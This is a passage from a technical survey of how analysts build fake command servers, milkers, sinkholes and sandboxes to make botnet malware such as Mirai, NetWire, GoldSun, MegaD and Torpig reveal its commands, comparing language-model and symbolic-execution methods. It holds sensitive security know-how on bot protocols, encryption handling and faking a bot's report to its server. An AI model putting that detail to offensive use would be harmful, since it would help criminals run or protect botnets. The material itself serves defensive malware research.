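The larger problem is that the variant changed Mirai's values but kept its structure. The bot still opened the conversation and laid out its orders in the same way, and it still registered its attacks in a function that many published analyses describe. A model that recognised Mirai could use prior knowledge to find that function and interpret the numbers in it, so it would only have to read them off. The five items about the layout of an order were the same in both experiments, so the variant didn't test them. The researchers say that the second experiment matched on "four primary items", not on 20.

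The experiment therefore shows that the model can read values out of a program whose design it probably knows, but not that it can work out an unfamiliar design. Xu and colleagues met a similar limit when they told their model to ignore what it knew about public protocols.

The test was also easier than real work in other ways. The researchers compiled both programs themselves for ordinary PC processors, while samples in circulation mostly target other processors and may be packed. Hasui and colleagues didn't measure how long the method took, what the model cost to run or how either compares with an analyst working by hand. They name Gafgyt as the next family to try, but its source code is also public. A version of Mirai with a redesigned message format and rearranged code would be a harder test.

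Prior knowledge helps the analyst read a sample, but it limits where the method adds something. One handwritten server already worked with all 402 Mirai samples in the CnCHunter test, so for Mirai a generated server is most useful for variants whose authors have changed the protocol. The method would help most with unfamiliar families, but nobody has yet shown that it works on them.

### Catching the model's mistakes

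Hasui and colleagues write that earlier research used language models only to assist static analysis, never to build a server that could communicate with malware. Other analysts' recent work also uses the models to assist static analysis. Check Point Research used ChatGPT to study code exported from a disassembler and to write decryption tools, and reports that this took hours, compared with days by hand. Cisco Talos connected language models to Ghidra and IDA Pro, a similar tool, and says the models assist analysts rather than replace them. Both uses would help someone writing a fake server by hand.

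Using a language model's help introduces errors. An analyst at the security company G DATA (2026) describes AI-written malware reports that were full of mistakes but still won praise from readers. The analyst adds that some researchers accept a model's cleaned-up version of disguised code as fact, even though they know parts of it are probably invented. The analyst decided to test the tools thoroughly after losing to an AI.

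A fake server has an advantage over a written report because it can be tested against the bot. If the model gets the handshake wrong, the bot disconnects or ignores every order. If the model swaps two attack numbers, the order for one attack produces the other's traffic, which an analyst can see in the captured packets.

An omitted command is much harder to catch. Suppose a model analysed the toy bot and missed the command that deletes files. Its server would still unlock the bot, start programs on request and pass every test the model wrote for it, but half the bot's handlers would never run. The model also wrote the 19 test cases for the variant's server, and such tests can only check commands the model has already found. To find a missing one, the analyst still has to compare the model's list with the dispatcher's branches.

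## Deriving the server's messages from the bot by symbolic execution

An analyst or a language model can read the tests in a bot's code and write commands that pass them, but symbolic execution can derive such commands mechanically. As in PISE, it runs the bot with its input left unknown and records the conditions the input must meet to follow each path through the code. A constraint solver then finds actual bytes that satisfy those conditions.

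### Running the toy bot on unknown bytes

Suppose the toy bot has just started and tries to read a message from the network. No server is there, so the symbolic execution engine supplies 64 unknown bytes. The bot first checks whether its counter is zero. The counter has a known value, so the engine follows that check as a processor would. Then the bot compares the message with the magic string. The result depends on the unknown bytes, so the engine makes two copies of the bot's state and continues with both. In one copy it adds the constraint that the first nine bytes spell MAGIC_STR and the tenth is zero, and in the other it adds the negation of that constraint.

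Each copy then asks for another message and receives 64 new unknowns. After two messages the engine has followed six paths:

| Constraint on the first message | Constraint on the second message | What the bot does |
|---|---|---|
| Not the magic string | Not the magic string | Nothing |
| Not the magic string | The magic string | Unlocks |
| The magic string | First byte is not 1 | Unlocks, then ignores the order |
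| The magic string | First byte is 1, second is neither 1 nor 2 | Unlocks, then raises its counter |
| The magic string | First byte is 1, second is 1 | Unlocks, then starts a program |
| The magic string | First byte is 1, second is 2 | Unlocks, then deletes a file |

To run the bot's first command, the engine gives the solver the constraints in the fifth row and gets back two messages that meet them. A random 64-byte message would pass the magic-string test about once in 2^80 tries, but the solver can take the ten required bytes directly from the constraints.

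The constraints don't restrict the program's name, so the solver could return any bytes for it. Borzacchiello and colleagues built a tool that adds its own constraints in such cases. When loosely constrained bytes reach a system function that expects a program, the tool uses the solver to check whether they could be the path of an executable file.

### Path explosion

The toy bot reads messages in an endless loop, and each new message multiplies the paths. A locked bot can react to a message in two ways and an unlocked bot in four, so *n* messages produce (4^*n* − 1)/3 + 1 paths, which is 22 after three messages and 349,526 after ten. This growth, called path explosion, is the main reason symbolic execution often fails on large programs.

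Small details of the code can greatly increase the number of paths. In the count above, the comparison with the magic string is a single step. If the engine goes inside the comparison function and splits at every character, the comparison can fail in ten ways instead of one, and three messages produce 1,156 paths. Most of these paths leave the bot unchanged. Real command handlers also contain loops and branches, so one command can produce many paths.

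Analysts can reduce the number of paths by replacing a library function with a short summary of its effects, choosing which paths to explore first, or starting close to the dispatcher instead of at the program's first instruction. But someone has to write the summaries, a poor search order can make the analysis run out of time before it reaches a handler, and starting late requires a person to find the dispatcher and set up the memory it needs.

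### From hidden dates to hidden commands

MineSweeper, an early system for analysing malware, looked for any behaviour that starts only when some condition holds. As Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues describe in *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, the user names a type of input, such as the clock or the network, and MineSweeper treats only that input as unknown. Instructions that don't depend on it run normally, which keeps the equations small. In the tests, no more than about one instruction in 20,000 needed symbolic treatment.

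MineSweeper took 28 minutes to analyse MyDoom, an email worm that attacks websites on set dates, and found both attack dates and the date on which the worm stops spreading. It also analysed Tribe Flood Network, a denial-of-service bot that receives its commands in the type of network message the "ping" tool uses. In 21 minutes it found 14 branches that depended on network data and solved for the command values. Brumley and colleagues had converted the bot from Linux to Windows because MineSweeper handled only Windows. They don't say how many commands the bot has, so the share of them that MineSweeper found is unknown.

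A commercial keylogger in the same tests shows the value of summaries. It records keystrokes only if a standard text-search function finds a chosen word in the title of the current window. MineSweeper split execution at each character inside that function and made very slow progress. After the researchers wrote a summary of the function, the whole analysis took two minutes.

Some conditions are too hard for any solver. Brumley and colleagues give the example of code that runs only if the SHA-1 hash of an input equals a stored value. Hash functions are designed to be hard to reverse, so the solver can't find the input. The engine could ignore the test and run the hidden code anyway, which would show the analyst what the code does, but a fake command server needs the input.

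They also point out that no tool can find all hidden behaviour in all programs, because the behaviour could depend on whether some arbitrary computation finishes, which no general method can decide. This limit matters less for bots, because a bot has to recognise its operator's orders quickly. Its tests are therefore usually simple, unless its author has protected them with cryptography.

In 2017, three of the four researchers who later built the servers for NetWire and GoldSun tried symbolic execution on GoldSun. They wrote summaries of 57 Windows functions and started the engine at the thread that runs the dispatcher. The engine explored single commands, then sequences of two, then sequences of three. Sequences of three were enough to reveal every command, because only the two opening echo commands have to come before any other.

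The study produced a set of reports, each listing the system calls on one path and the bytes that make the bot take that path. It did not produce a server that the bot could talk to. Lucca, Crochet and colleagues, in *On Exploiting Symbolic Execution to Improve the Analysis of RAT Samples*, credit the study with finding the commands faster than manual static analysis. They also criticise it for covering only one sample, relying on an analyst to find the relevant code, and producing reports that are hard to interpret.

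### Why two traces can't simply be joined

Borzacchiello and colleagues wanted a server that triggers as many of the bot's commands as possible in one session. Symbolic execution rarely finds such a session directly, because path explosion usually stops it after a single command. For the toy bot, with time for two messages, it produces two useful traces. Both contain the magic string and one order, which is to run Program.exe in the first trace and to delete File.doc in the second.

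If the server sent the messages from the trace that runs Program.exe and then those from the trace that deletes the file, the bot would not delete the file. In each trace the order starts with byte 1 because it is the first order after the magic string. Once the bot has run Program.exe, its counter stands at 2, so it discards both the second magic string, whose first byte is M, and the order to delete the file, whose first byte is still 1. It would discard that order even if the second magic string were left out.

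The analyst could exercise both handlers by building two servers and restarting the bot to run each trace separately. This may even be better for studying one command at a time. But NetWire yielded more than 2,000 traces, and separate sessions don't show how commands interact.

### From separate traces to one session

Borzacchiello and colleagues first collected the traces with S2E, a platform that runs the whole computer symbolically, including Windows and its libraries. They therefore did not need the function summaries used in the 2017 study, but they still attached code to more than 70 Windows functions, either to insert unknown bytes or to record a call. The engine runs each path for a fixed number of instructions before moving to the next, so no single path can use up all the time.

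Each trace lists the recorded system calls, the bytes the solver chose, and the branches the bot took after each message. It also includes where in the code each call occurred, so two commands that both start a program remain distinct. The tool discards any trace without an interesting system call, which removes failed logins and invalid orders. Of the toy bot's six paths, only the two that run a program or delete a file remain.

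The tool then merges the traces into a tree, much as Prospex does with recorded sessions. Each internal node is a moment when the bot waits for a message. The toy bot's tree runs from the start to the first wait and then to the second, where it splits in two. One side ends after the bot runs a program, and the other ends after it deletes a file. For real bots, the tool also merges paths that make the same system calls but take different branches in the code. It keeps the list of branches for every merged path, so it has several routes to try later.

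Next, the tool guesses how the branches connect. Many bots return to the dispatcher after each command, so it adds a link from the end of one branch back to the point where the other begins. For the toy bot, the guess is that after running a program the bot waits for another command and could then be told to delete a file, though the tool has not observed this.

To check the guess, the tool runs the bot symbolically again. It can now avoid most of the path explosion because the traces tell it which way to go:

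- Up to the end of the original trace, the engine follows exactly the branches in the recording, and no other path arises.
- Across the guessed link there is no recording to follow, so the engine explores freely, within a time and memory limit, until some path reaches the expected waiting point.
- From there the engine steers towards the recorded branches of the next command but allows a set number of deviations, because earlier commands may have changed the bot's state.

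The recorded branches guide the engine, but the solver computes new message bytes. In the toy bot, the test that compares the first byte with the counter has the same outcome as before, but the counter is now 2, so the constraint becomes "first byte equals 2". The solver then returns an order to delete File.doc that the bot will accept, even though the tool was never told that the protocol has a sequence number.

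If the check fails, the tool moves the guessed link back to an earlier waiting point and tries again. For example, if a version of the toy bot locked itself after every order, a link back to the point after login would fail. A link to the point before login would work, and the session would contain the magic string twice. If every earlier point fails, the tool leaves that branch out and tries to cover it in a separate session. In the worst case, it ends up with as many sessions as traces.

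Finally, the tool writes a server for each session that passed the check. The server accepts the bot's connections and sends the bytes that the solver found each time the bot reads. For the toy bot, the server sends three messages of 64 bytes each. This length prevents the bot from reading two orders as one. The analyst redirects the bot's connection to this server and watches what the bot does.

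The generated server is thus a fixed script that makes the bot run each handler along one path, with arguments the solver picked. An analyst using a handwritten server can instead retry a command with a different file name. Joining the traces does not reach any new handlers, because every command in the final session already appeared in a trace.

### What the method exposed in NetWire and GoldSun

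Borzacchiello and colleagues tested the method on two real trojans. One was a NetWire variant that Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL) had examined in 2014, and CIRCL's *TR-23 Analysis* covers its entire command structure. The researchers ran the generated servers alongside the trojans and confirmed that the servers handled the commands described in public reports.

| | NetWire | GoldSun |
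|---|---|---|
| Commands in the bot | 51 | 16 |
| Traces collected | over 2,000 | over 300 |
| Commands that the traces reached | 41 | 16 |
| Commands left after discarding traces without recorded system calls | 30 | 16 |
| Commands that ran in one session | 30 | 16 |
| Coverage | 59% | 100% |

The tool lost 21 of NetWire's commands at two stages. Ten "led to internal crashes" while it was collecting traces. The paper doesn't explain what crashed, but the wording suggests a fault in the prototype rather than a defense in NetWire. If so, better engineering could recover these commands.

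The tool reached another 11 commands but dropped them because their traces contained no interesting system call. A handler makes no such call if it only changes a setting inside the bot or uses Windows functions missing from the researchers' list. The tool can't distinguish either kind from an invalid order. A longer list would probably recover some of these commands, but not those whose effects stay inside the bot. The loss isn't trivial, since the paper lists taking screenshots among NetWire's abilities and none of the 30 commands in the final session has that label.

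The tool combined the remaining 30 commands into a single session without difficulty. The command that sets a password came first in every trace, and each of the other 29 formed a branch, so the tool had to guess 28 links to connect the branches.

GoldSun was harder to join, even though the tool reached every command. The tool first guessed that the bot would return to its deepest waiting point after each command. Several of those guesses failed, and it had to link back to earlier points. Judging by the published path, the final session sends nine commands, goes back through the opening exchange, and then sends the other six. The paper doesn't say which command made this necessary. (The 2017 study puts the number of GoldSun commands at 17, but the diagram of the dispatcher that the later paper takes from it shows 16.)

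Both results required an analyst to find the dispatcher loop and the thread that runs it, and to point out any branches that had to be forced to reach the loop. In NetWire, the loop was easy to spot because it has so many cases. For GoldSun, the researchers also required the session to end with the command that makes the dispatcher stop. They say a simple rule could detect such commands automatically.

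The analyst also has to recreate some of the conditions under which the tool solved the equations. The server for GoldSun works only if the infected machine has the same host name and hardware address as the one analyzed. NetWire's first message depends on the clock, so the analyst has to make the clock function return the same value as during the analysis. The tool reports both requirements when it generates the server.

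The analysis ran on a 16-core server, with limits of 6 hours and 32 GB of memory for collecting traces, then 12 hours and 64 GB for checking the joined sessions. The paper doesn't report how long the analysis of either trojan took. At up to 18 hours a sample, the method suits a trojan worth studying closely, but not thousands of new samples a day. Two samples are also too few to show how often it would succeed.

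The method can't follow a bot that talks to its server over several channels or in several threads at once. It also assumes that a command causes the system calls that follow it, so a bot that scans for victims while it waits for commands would add unrelated calls to the traces.

### Why a shared key is no obstacle but a private key is

Whether encryption defeats a solver depends on who holds the key. Suppose the toy bot applied XOR with 32 to every byte it received. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ, so applying it twice with the same number restores the original. The first constraint becomes "the first byte, XOR 32, equals 77", where 77 is the code for M, and the solver returns 109. GoldSun uses a scheme of this type, with the key stored in the program.

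If the server instead sends the key in its opening message, the key byte is also unknown. This makes the constraints easier to solve, because any key will do as long as the encrypted order matches it. The generated server sends a matching key and order. The same method works when the key changes mid-session, as GoldSun allows.

No solver can break the AES encryption that NetWire uses, but the solver doesn't have to, because the key depends partly on data that the server sends. The analyst's tool generates the server, so it can set that data in advance, which makes the key a known number.

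The way NetWire applies AES probably helps as well. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team describes NetWire traffic as encrypted in output feedback mode. In this mode, AES turns the key and a starting value into a stream of bytes, and the program combines the stream with the message by XOR. Once the key and starting value are known, the program's decryption of each byte of an order reduces to a single XOR with a known byte. If the variant in the experiment worked in the same way, the unknown bytes never passed through AES. If a bot did pass them through AES, the solver would face a much harder problem, even with a known key.

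Public-key schemes remove this advantage because the operator's private key is never on the victim's machine. To write a valid order, the solver would need to find bytes that only the private key can produce, which such schemes are designed to prevent. Bots that accept only signed commands raise the same problem. Borzacchiello and colleagues expect symbolic execution to fail here.

They suggest a way around encryption for bots that call the standard Windows decryption functions. The engine could intercept the call and return a valid order, as if the decryption had succeeded, and the analyst would set up the same interception on the machine where the bot runs. They did not build this, and it would not help with a bot that includes its own decryption code.

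### Covering a whole family of trojans

Lucca and colleagues at the Université catholique de Louvain object that the method above is slow, because it runs all of Windows symbolically, and that it needs an analyst. They instead use function summaries, as the 2017 study did, and wrote more than 100 for the Windows functions that their main example, the trojan Warzone, uses. Warzone has more than 20 commands, including keylogging and remote command prompts.

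A summary also lets the researchers limit the results a function can return. Their summary of the function that reports the Windows version returns an unknown number between 5 and 10, the range the documentation allows, so the engine doesn't explore impossible cases. Other summaries never return a value that would reveal a sandbox, so the engine doesn't follow the paths on which the trojan detects one and becomes inactive.

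They also changed the search order. A depth-first search follows one path as far as it goes, and in a bot it never leaves the dispatcher's infinite loop. A breadth-first search advances all paths together and wastes effort on duplicate paths. Warzone, for example, gains administrator rights in different ways on different versions of Windows, so the search explores all the later code again for each version.

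The researchers used a depth-first search that prefers paths to instructions the engine has not yet visited. This suits a dispatcher because each new command leads to new code. In the same time limit, the search reached 10,264 instructions, compared with 4,141 for breadth-first search and 2,828 for plain depth-first search. They report that it found all of Warzone's commands, though they give no exact number.

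This preference can delay the discovery of commands that depend on others. Suppose the toy bot accepted the order to delete a file only after it had run two programs. Running the second program uses no new code, so the search would put off the one path that leads to the delete handler until it could find no new instructions on other paths.

Some functions stall the engine even with a good search order. In ten-minute test runs without any special treatment, the engine spent most of its time in Warzone's cryptographic functions. Lucca and colleagues found such functions by seeing where the engine got stuck, worked out what each did, and replaced it with a short Python equivalent, which they checked by comparing outputs. After all the replacements, these functions took a negligible share of the run time.

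The manual work can be reused across a malware family. A pattern-matching program finds the same slow functions in other Warzone samples and inserts the replacements, which let the researchers analyse 35 samples on an ordinary laptop. They acknowledge that a malware author could break the matching by rearranging the code of those functions.

How well the method works still depends on the sample. Their second example, MagicRAT, is a trojan attributed to the North Korean group Lazarus. It contains the large Qt programming framework, and the engine got stuck in Qt's logging code. The researchers had to use Ghidra to find 17 settings that control this optional code and fix their values before the analysis could reach the trojan's own behaviour. They then found that its commands mainly rename, move and delete files and run terminal commands.

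The output is a report that gives, for each command, the message that triggers it and the system calls that follow. The command that removes Warzone, for instance, appears as a sequence of calls that delete a registry key, start a new process and exit. A defender can learn from this what the trojan can do and what traces to look for. But the traces come from the engine's model of Windows, so an error in a summary produces an error in the report. To see a command run on a real machine, the analyst still has to write a server that sends the message.

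### Changing the bot, or reading it with a language model

Symbolic execution can also be used to change the malware instead of imitating its server. *Malware MultiVerse* (2021) presents MalVerse, a tool that finds which function inputs and return values lead to malicious behaviour, then patches the program so that those functions supply the right values. The patched sample runs in an ordinary sandbox. In tests on Linux and Windows malware, MalVerse could automatically patch the most common evasion checks, such as checks for an attached debugger. The survey *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) adds that MalVerse uses a statistical model to steer the search towards paths likely to be malicious.

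Patching is convenient for a one-off check but less suited to a bot, which needs a different order for each command and may depend on state built up by earlier commands. A server can send those orders in sequence without modifying the sample.

Hasui and colleagues argue that a language model is better for generating a server. They cite path explosion, the difficulty of solving equations that involve cryptography, and Borzacchiello and colleagues' having tested only remote access trojans. The concern about path explosion is fair, since symbolic execution needed an analyst's hints and a large budget for both trojans. The concern about cryptography applies mainly to public-key schemes and hashes, because symbolic execution handled the symmetric ciphers in NetWire and GoldSun. Hasui and colleagues don't report running the symbolic method on Mirai, so nobody can yet say which method would expose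 more of the same bot.

The two methods also fail differently. A language model can invent a value, whereas the solver's bytes satisfy the tests that the engine followed in the code, and the second exploration confirms that the whole session is consistent. Both methods can omit a command without warning. For example, the NetWire server works, but 21 commands never run.

The two methods could also complement each other. Borzacchiello and colleagues need a person to locate the dispatcher and its thread. Hasui and colleagues' model already finds functions in reconstructed source code, so a model could supply those locations, and the solver could then produce the messages.

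## Using live servers and sinkholes

All the servers described so far send commands that an analyst, a language model or a solver has prepared. While the operator's own server is still up, an analyst can instead let the bot connect to it and wait for commands. These arrive with real arguments, and the operator supplies any extra programs they need, such as the ones that three of GoldSun's commands launch. The analyst doesn't have to understand the protocol, because the bot already implements it.

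When a bot connects to a live server, the operator rather than the analyst decides which handlers run and when, and some of those handlers attack other people. The analyst therefore needs containment, rules that let the bot communicate enough to receive orders but stop it from harming anyone outside the laboratory.

### Letting a bot talk without letting it do harm

*Studying Spamming Botnets Using Botlab* (John, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2009) describes a system at the University of Washington that ran spam bots and kept them in contact with their command servers. It found new bots through the spam sent to about 200,000 university email addresses. Roughly 1% of the 100,000 or so links in each day's spam led to malicious programs or to pages that install them.

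Blocking all of a bot's traffic is safe but reveals little, while letting all of it out may help the bot flood websites, break into computers and send spam. Botlab therefore restricts traffic without blocking all of it. It drops traffic to ports linked to known weaknesses and to privileged ports, the ones below 1024 that standard services use. It also limits how many connections a bot opens, how much data it sends and how long it runs. Once a person has examined a bot's traffic and judged part of it safe, Botlab lets only that part reach the internet. Someone has to make these exceptions because a blanket rule can block traffic the analyst wants, such as MegaD's traffic to its command server, which used the privileged port 443.

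Botlab redirects outgoing email to a fake mail server that accepts every message and delivers none. Some bots detected the fake server. One would not send spam because the server's greeting didn't contain the domain name the bot had requested, so the researchers changed the greeting. A version of Rustock sent its spam through Hotmail accounts, so they imitated Hotmail's login and sending process, using fake security certificates. This worked only because that version didn't check the certificates.

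MegaD sends a test email to a mail server that its operators run, and that server returns an identifier for the message. The bot passes the identifier to its command server, which gives no further orders until it has confirmed that the message arrived. So John and colleagues had to let email for that one mail server out to the internet.

GQ, a malware farm that Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues described in 2011, controls each connection separately. The infected machines sit behind a gateway, which refers each new connection to a containment server. That server can let the connection through, slow it down, drop it, send it to another address, answer it from inside the farm, or rewrite its contents. Analysts start by letting nothing out. They look at what the bot tried to do, permit the exchange that seems necessary and harmless, and run the bot again.

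Under rules like these, an analyst would let the toy bot reach its server but would answer all other connections from inside the lab. If the operator then ordered the bot to run a program, the same rules would apply to that program's connections, and the analyst would see where it tried to go.

John and colleagues were confident that their work had been safe, but they acknowledge that any traffic from an unknown program carries some risk for whoever receives it. They also argue that a determined operator could make safe research extremely difficult. MegaD's mail test used a server that was easy to recognise, so the researchers could let the test message out and block the rest. If the operators had hidden a few of their own addresses among the ordinary recipients and dropped any bot whose spam failed to arrive, an analyst could have kept the bot in use only by sending real spam.

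### Reporting a success that never happened

An analyst can sometimes get past a command server's test of a bot by changing the bot's report. Caballero and colleagues ran MegaD in a network that blocked all outgoing email. The command server ordered the bot to test whether it could send spam. The test failed, the bot reported an error, and it received no more spam work.

They then started a new conversation and paused the bot just before it encrypted the error report, while the report was still readable and in a known place in memory. They overwrote it with the message that reports success, which fitted exactly because the two messages are the same length once padded. They then resumed the bot, which encrypted the new message itself. From then on the server sent the bot spam templates and address lists, although the bot couldn't send any email.

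The researchers could write a valid report, including the cookie for the current conversation, because they had already recovered the format of MegaD's messages.

The edit exposed a part of the bot that blocking alone could not, since the bot receives templates and address lists only after a successful test. But the edit's success is hard to reconcile with John and colleagues' account, in which the server confirmed that the test email had arrived. The operators may have changed the check between the two studies or applied it only to some bots. In general, a false report works only until the operator compares it with other evidence.

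### Collecting orders with imitation bots

An analyst who only wants to read the operator's orders can use a milker instead of running the bot. A milker is a program that imitates the bot's side of the conversation, asks for work and saves whatever arrives. It contains none of the bot's harmful code, so containment is much simpler, but its author has to understand the bot's protocol and encryption. A milker also has no handlers to run, so to see what an order does, the analyst has to send the order to a real bot in a closed network.

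Cho, Caballero and colleagues (2010), in *Insights from the Inside*, used milkers on MegaD, which had produced a third of all spam at its peak, from 27 October 2009 to 18 February 2010. This was easier because the template servers, which supply the text of the spam, gave templates to any program that presented a random 16-byte identifier, even if it had never contacted the master servers that issue orders. The master servers were disguised as ordinary websites and returned a fixed test page. A search engine had indexed that page, and a search for its text led to four servers, which the milkers confirmed were master servers.

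On 6 November the security company FireEye took down much of MegaD's network. The templates on a surviving server stayed the same for a week, then began to point to a new mail server on 13 November. Sixteen days after the takedown, MegaD was sending more spam than before. Cho and colleagues infer that the operators had no spare servers ready. They think the operators recovered by infecting new machines, which cost as little as $6 per thousand, rather than through any mechanism for regaining old bots.

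Over the four months, the milkers collected 271,000 templates from seven servers in two groups. The servers in one group stayed the same throughout and ran a single Viagra campaign. The other group's servers changed often, and it updated its templates more frequently, also sent job scams, and recruited money mules, who move stolen money. Cho and colleagues suggest that different people may have managed the two groups, although lasting damage from the takedown or unequal profits could explain some of the differences.

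A defender learns much more from all this about the operators' business than about the bot. Each template is new input to the same spam code, so 271,000 templates may run no more of the bot's command handlers than one would.

Milkers still work on recent botnets. Weyns, Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *From Mirai to Gorilla*, studied a botnet based on Mirai whose operators sold attacks to customers. They took the protocol from the bot's code and ran five milkers on different continents from October 2024 to June 2025. The operators sent every order to all active bots, so one milker would have seen the same attacks. The operators moved between nine command servers, and the researchers followed them by collecting new copies of the bot.

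In October 2024 the operators began to disguise their orders by shifting each byte by three and putting a SHA-256 hash in front. A plain hash uses no secret, so anyone who has read the bot's code can compute it. The researchers' records matched the attack counts on the operators' website, which is good evidence that the milkers missed little.

Weyns and colleagues also used the service to launch 12 attacks on their own infrastructure. As customers, they could choose the attacks, which someone running a milker can't do, and measure what the botnet did in response. The obvious objection is that this can mean paying criminals.

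Analysts can also study seized servers. *Master of Puppets* (2015) examines the source code of the command server for Cutwail, one of the largest spam botnets between 2007 and 2012. Academics, internet providers and police had obtained the code in a takedown in late 2010. Such code helps measure coverage because it should contain a way to issue every order the operator can give, including those that nobody gave while analysts were watching. Dark Reading reports that records from Cutwail's servers listed 87.7 billion emails sent between 30 July and 25 August 2010, or more than three billion a day.

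### Finding a live server for an old bot

These methods need a live server, but most bots outlast their servers. *C2Miner* (Davanian, Faloutsos and Lindorfer, 2024) extends CnCHunter, the tool that redirects an old bot's connection to other addresses. Protocols change little within a family, so a bot whose own server has gone should be able to talk to a newer server of the same family. A running bot can also encrypt its messages and respond to the server's, which BotScan's recordings cannot do.

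C2Miner takes one or more old bots and a list of candidate addresses and ports from the user. It first runs each bot cut off from the internet, with simulated services, to work out which connection is meant for the command server. It then changes that connection's destination inside the infected machine to each candidate in turn, and lets only the bot's opening messages out.

Deciding whether a candidate is a command server is difficult, because ordinary servers answer too. A web server may respond to a bot's greeting with an error message, for example. The researchers tested three rules on 34 command servers and 39 ordinary ones:

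| Rule for accepting a candidate | Share of accepted candidates that were command servers | Share of command servers found |
|---|---|---|
| It sends any data | 44% | 100% |
| It exchanges data and the bot doesn't keep reconnecting | 100% | 62% |
| The conversation matches a known fingerprint | 100% | 79% |

The reconnection rule works because a bot that gets a meaningless answer usually reconnects. A fingerprint is the sequence of message lengths and directions in a conversation. In one fingerprint, the bot sends 11 bytes, the server answers with 4, and the bot sends 1 more. C2Miner needs no key because encryption hides the contents of messages but often leaves these patterns visible.

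Davanian and colleagues report an F1 score of 86% for the fingerprint rule, but the figures in the table give 88%. Two false alarms among the 39 ordinary servers would explain the difference. The researchers mention that the rule can mistake a harmless chat server for a command server, because some bots use the same chat protocol. At two false alarms in 39, a search covering 1,000 ordinary servers of this kind would wrongly accept about 50.

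Earlier steps can also fail. C2Miner identified the right connection for 90% of the bots in the main test. Some bots, if started without a particular argument, keep contacting a harmless decoy address. Others didn't contact their server within the three minutes allowed.

In a separate test, 84% of pairs of bots with similar fingerprints could communicate with each other's servers. The researchers then ran a small search in January 2022 with one Mirai bot and one Gafgyt bot, both at least six months old, covering 1,536 addresses and 12 ports three times a day for six days. They found six live command servers, five of them with the Gafgyt bot. Neither bot would have found these servers on its own, because the servers named in their code were dead.

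The six servers answered only 15% of all probes, or 31% of those sent between each server's first and last answers. At a 15% answer rate, a day's three probes would all fail to detect a server 61% of the time, but all 18 probes would fail only about 5% of the time. As in BotScan's search, servers that never answered are missing from the data.

Davanian and colleagues stopped once a server answered, so they didn't find out whether the operators would have sent the old bots any commands. To see any commands, an analyst would have to leave the bot connected, under containment, and wait. An old bot might also lack handlers for commands the operator has added since.

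### Taking over the address

Defenders sometimes go further and take over the address that the bots contact. A server they run there is called a sinkhole. They may register a domain name that the operator has let expire or hasn't registered yet, or get a court order that makes the company in charge of the name point it elsewhere. They may also acquire an IP address from a hosting company. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia paid $7 for an IP address that one version of the PlugX trojan was still contacting.

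The infected machines then connect to the sinkhole. Defenders learn each machine's network address, when it connects and what the bot sends in its greeting, which is enough to warn many victims through their internet providers. The number of addresses can differ from the number of victims, because one machine can appear under many addresses and many machines can share one. Sekoia saw about 2.5 million addresses in six months, but only 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day.

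A sinkhole that only listens exposes no more handlers than any other silent listener. But it can reveal a great deal about a bot that sends stolen data without waiting for a command, as Torpig did.

Torpig stole passwords and card details, and calculated the names of its servers from the date. In *Your Botnet Is My Botnet*, Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2009) describe how they worked out the calculation and registered names for the coming weeks that the operators hadn't registered. From 25 January 2009 the bots reported to the researchers. After ten days the operators sent out an update that changed the calculation. By then the researchers had about 70 gigabytes of data, including login details for 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions. The bots had connected from about 1.2 million IP addresses, but the researchers used identifiers in the bots' reports to estimate that there were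 about 180,000 machines.

The researchers' server had to reply to the bots, because a bot that got no valid reply would have tried another domain name, and the criminals had already registered some of those. The server always sent the short acknowledgement that Torpig's protocol uses when there are no new instructions. The researchers could have sent an empty list of target websites, which might have stopped some of the theft. They didn't, because they couldn't foresee the consequences if, for example, an infected machine was a server in a hospital.

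### Simulating a takedown in the laboratory

A bot's search for a backup server is also dormant behaviour, triggered when the bot loses its main server. *Detecting Malware's Failover C&C Strategies with SQUEEZE* (Neugschwandtner, Milani Comparetti and Platzer, 2011) describes a sandbox that deliberately triggers this search.

Blocking all traffic doesn't work well because many infections begin with a small program that has to download the real bot, and many bots first check their internet connection by visiting a popular website. Squeeze therefore saves a snapshot of the whole machine whenever the malware tries to contact a new address. It can allow the connection, see what the malware does, then return to the snapshot and block the connection instead. Each new address doubles the number of possible combinations, so Squeeze uses what is already known about command servers to decide which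 combinations to try.

The researchers tried two strategies. In the block-first strategy, Squeeze lets the malware run until it contacts a known command server. It blocks that server and then each later address the malware tries, unblocking an address only if the malware stops communicating. In the allow-first strategy, Squeeze lets every connection through until the traffic matches a signature, a pattern typical of a command server. It then goes back and blocks that connection.

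Bots often wait before trying a backup, so Squeeze also shortens delays and moves the machine's clock forward. One sample from the Pakes family revealed 20 more addresses, but only after Squeeze had skipped more than half an hour of waiting.

| | Block first | Allow first | Allow first, in routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 4,013 | 4,333 | over 32,000 |
| Command servers seen in an ordinary sandbox run | 1,599 | 938 | 2,338 |
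| Further servers that Squeeze revealed | 201 | 185 | 278 |
| Increase | 12.6% | 19.7% | 12% |

Squeeze's headline result was enlarging an automatically generated blacklist of command servers by 19.7%. This was the largest of the three increases, in large part because the original list was smaller. Per hundred samples, the block-first strategy revealed 5.0 new servers and the allow-first strategy 4.3. The researchers ran the strategies on different samples, so the gap between 12.6% and 19.7% doesn't show that one strategy is better. All three results count only servers whose traffic matched a signature, so Squeeze may have found others that used an unfamiliar format.

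Many bots had no visible fallback. In the block-first test, Squeeze recognised and blocked a command server for 54% of samples. About four in five of those, or 44% of all samples, did nothing more on the network within the six minutes allowed. Palevo, by contrast, tried a second fixed address and then generated domain names from a formula. One sample tried 42 such names. A defender who knows the formula can register the names first, as the Torpig researchers did.

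Squeeze lets live malware reach the internet, so it has containment rules much like Botlab's. It sends the malware's email to a local server, limits connections and redirects common attacks to a decoy. Neugschwandtner and colleagues had received one complaint in four years of running their sandbox with these rules. This is reassuring but incomplete evidence, because victims must notice an attack and trace it before they can complain.

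### Sinkholes that send commands

A sinkhole that sends orders acts as a fake command server for machines that belong to other people. The toy bot has no command to remove itself, so defenders could use its command 1 only to start a removal program that they had already put on the machine by some other means. Many real bots have a command to stop or uninstall, and many can download updates.

Police and their partners have used both kinds of function. Public announcements and court filings describe five of the best-known cases:

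| Botnet | What the defenders sent | Legal authority | Machines | Main limit or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | The bot's own stop command | US civil court order, then victims' written consent for removal | About 2 million infected; about 19,000 removals | The bot started again after a reboot |
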